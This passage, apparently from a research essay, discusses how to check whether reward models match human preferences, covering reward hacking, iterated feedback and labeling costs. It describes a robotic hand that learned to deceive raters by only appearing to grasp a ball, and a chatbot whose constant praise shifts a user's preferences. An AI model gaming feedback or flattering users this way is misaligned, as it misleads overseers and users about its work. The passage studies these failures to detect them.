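Developers already collect new feedback during training for similar reasons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* describes a procedure that repeatedly optimizes a proxy, collects people's preferences about the resulting behavior and corrects the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of optimization into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score in proportion to the logarithm of $k$. They note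 that this relationship cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds, and that dividing the optimization does not remove the loss from random error. Developers could combine either method with the restricted rule by collecting the new feedback in more than one format.

The test seems to require a manageable amount of labeling. Testing 1,000 pairs six times with each of four methods takes about 36,000 answers, since each rating or price question has to be asked about both replies. Aouad and colleagues trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. In their experiments, the improvement a reward model can support grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, if developers allow enough optimization. By that formula, a developer who replaced 36,000 of 300,000 comparisons with test answers would lose only about half a percent of the improvement. Price questions take longer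 to answer than choices, so the actual loss would be somewhat larger.

Repeating the methods will not help if the optimized outputs mislead people under every method. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to only look as if it was grasping a ball. People watching through the same camera would probably choose the deceptive video, rate it highly and pay more for it. The pair would be convergent, and a reward model that scored the video low would appear to have missed a preference.

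Bernheim's condition that judgments must not rest on a misunderstanding covers this case. In one of Bernheim's examples, a woman named Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers seeing bananas in it, but it contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. Her choice of box therefore doesn't show which fruit she prefers. To meet Bernheim's condition, the researcher should show people the robotic hand from a second angle, or tell them which claims in a reply are false, and count the pair as convergent only if the methods still agree. This becomes harder as AI systems produce work that people cannot easily check. If people's answers are uninformed, agreement among them is weak evidence, however many methods the researcher uses.

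### Preferences that change with use

Optimized outputs may also change what people prefer. Suppose a user spends six months with a chatbot that praises every draft he shows it. All four methods show that he prefers frank comments at the start and praise at the end. Both results are convergent, but a reward model that scores praise higher is wrong about his preference at the start and right at the end. A researcher who tests only at the end would find no proxy failure, even though the chatbot helped produce the preference that its reward model matches.

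She can detect this by testing people before and after they use the chatbot, and testing a similar group who never use it. If only the users' preferences change, the chatbot is the likely cause. Deciding which preference should count is harder. Bernheim and Rangel would probably treat the time of asking as another ancillary condition, and the restricted rule can do the same by requiring the methods to agree both before and after use. The pair would then be open, and the developer could not cite the user's new taste for praise to prove the reward model right.

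This strict version would also exclude changes for the better. A user who disliked frank comments at first may come to value them after seeing his drafts improve. His early and late answers would conflict, just as they do for the user who learned to like praise. To count only the later preference, the researcher would need evidence outside the four methods, such as whether independent readers think his drafts have improved.
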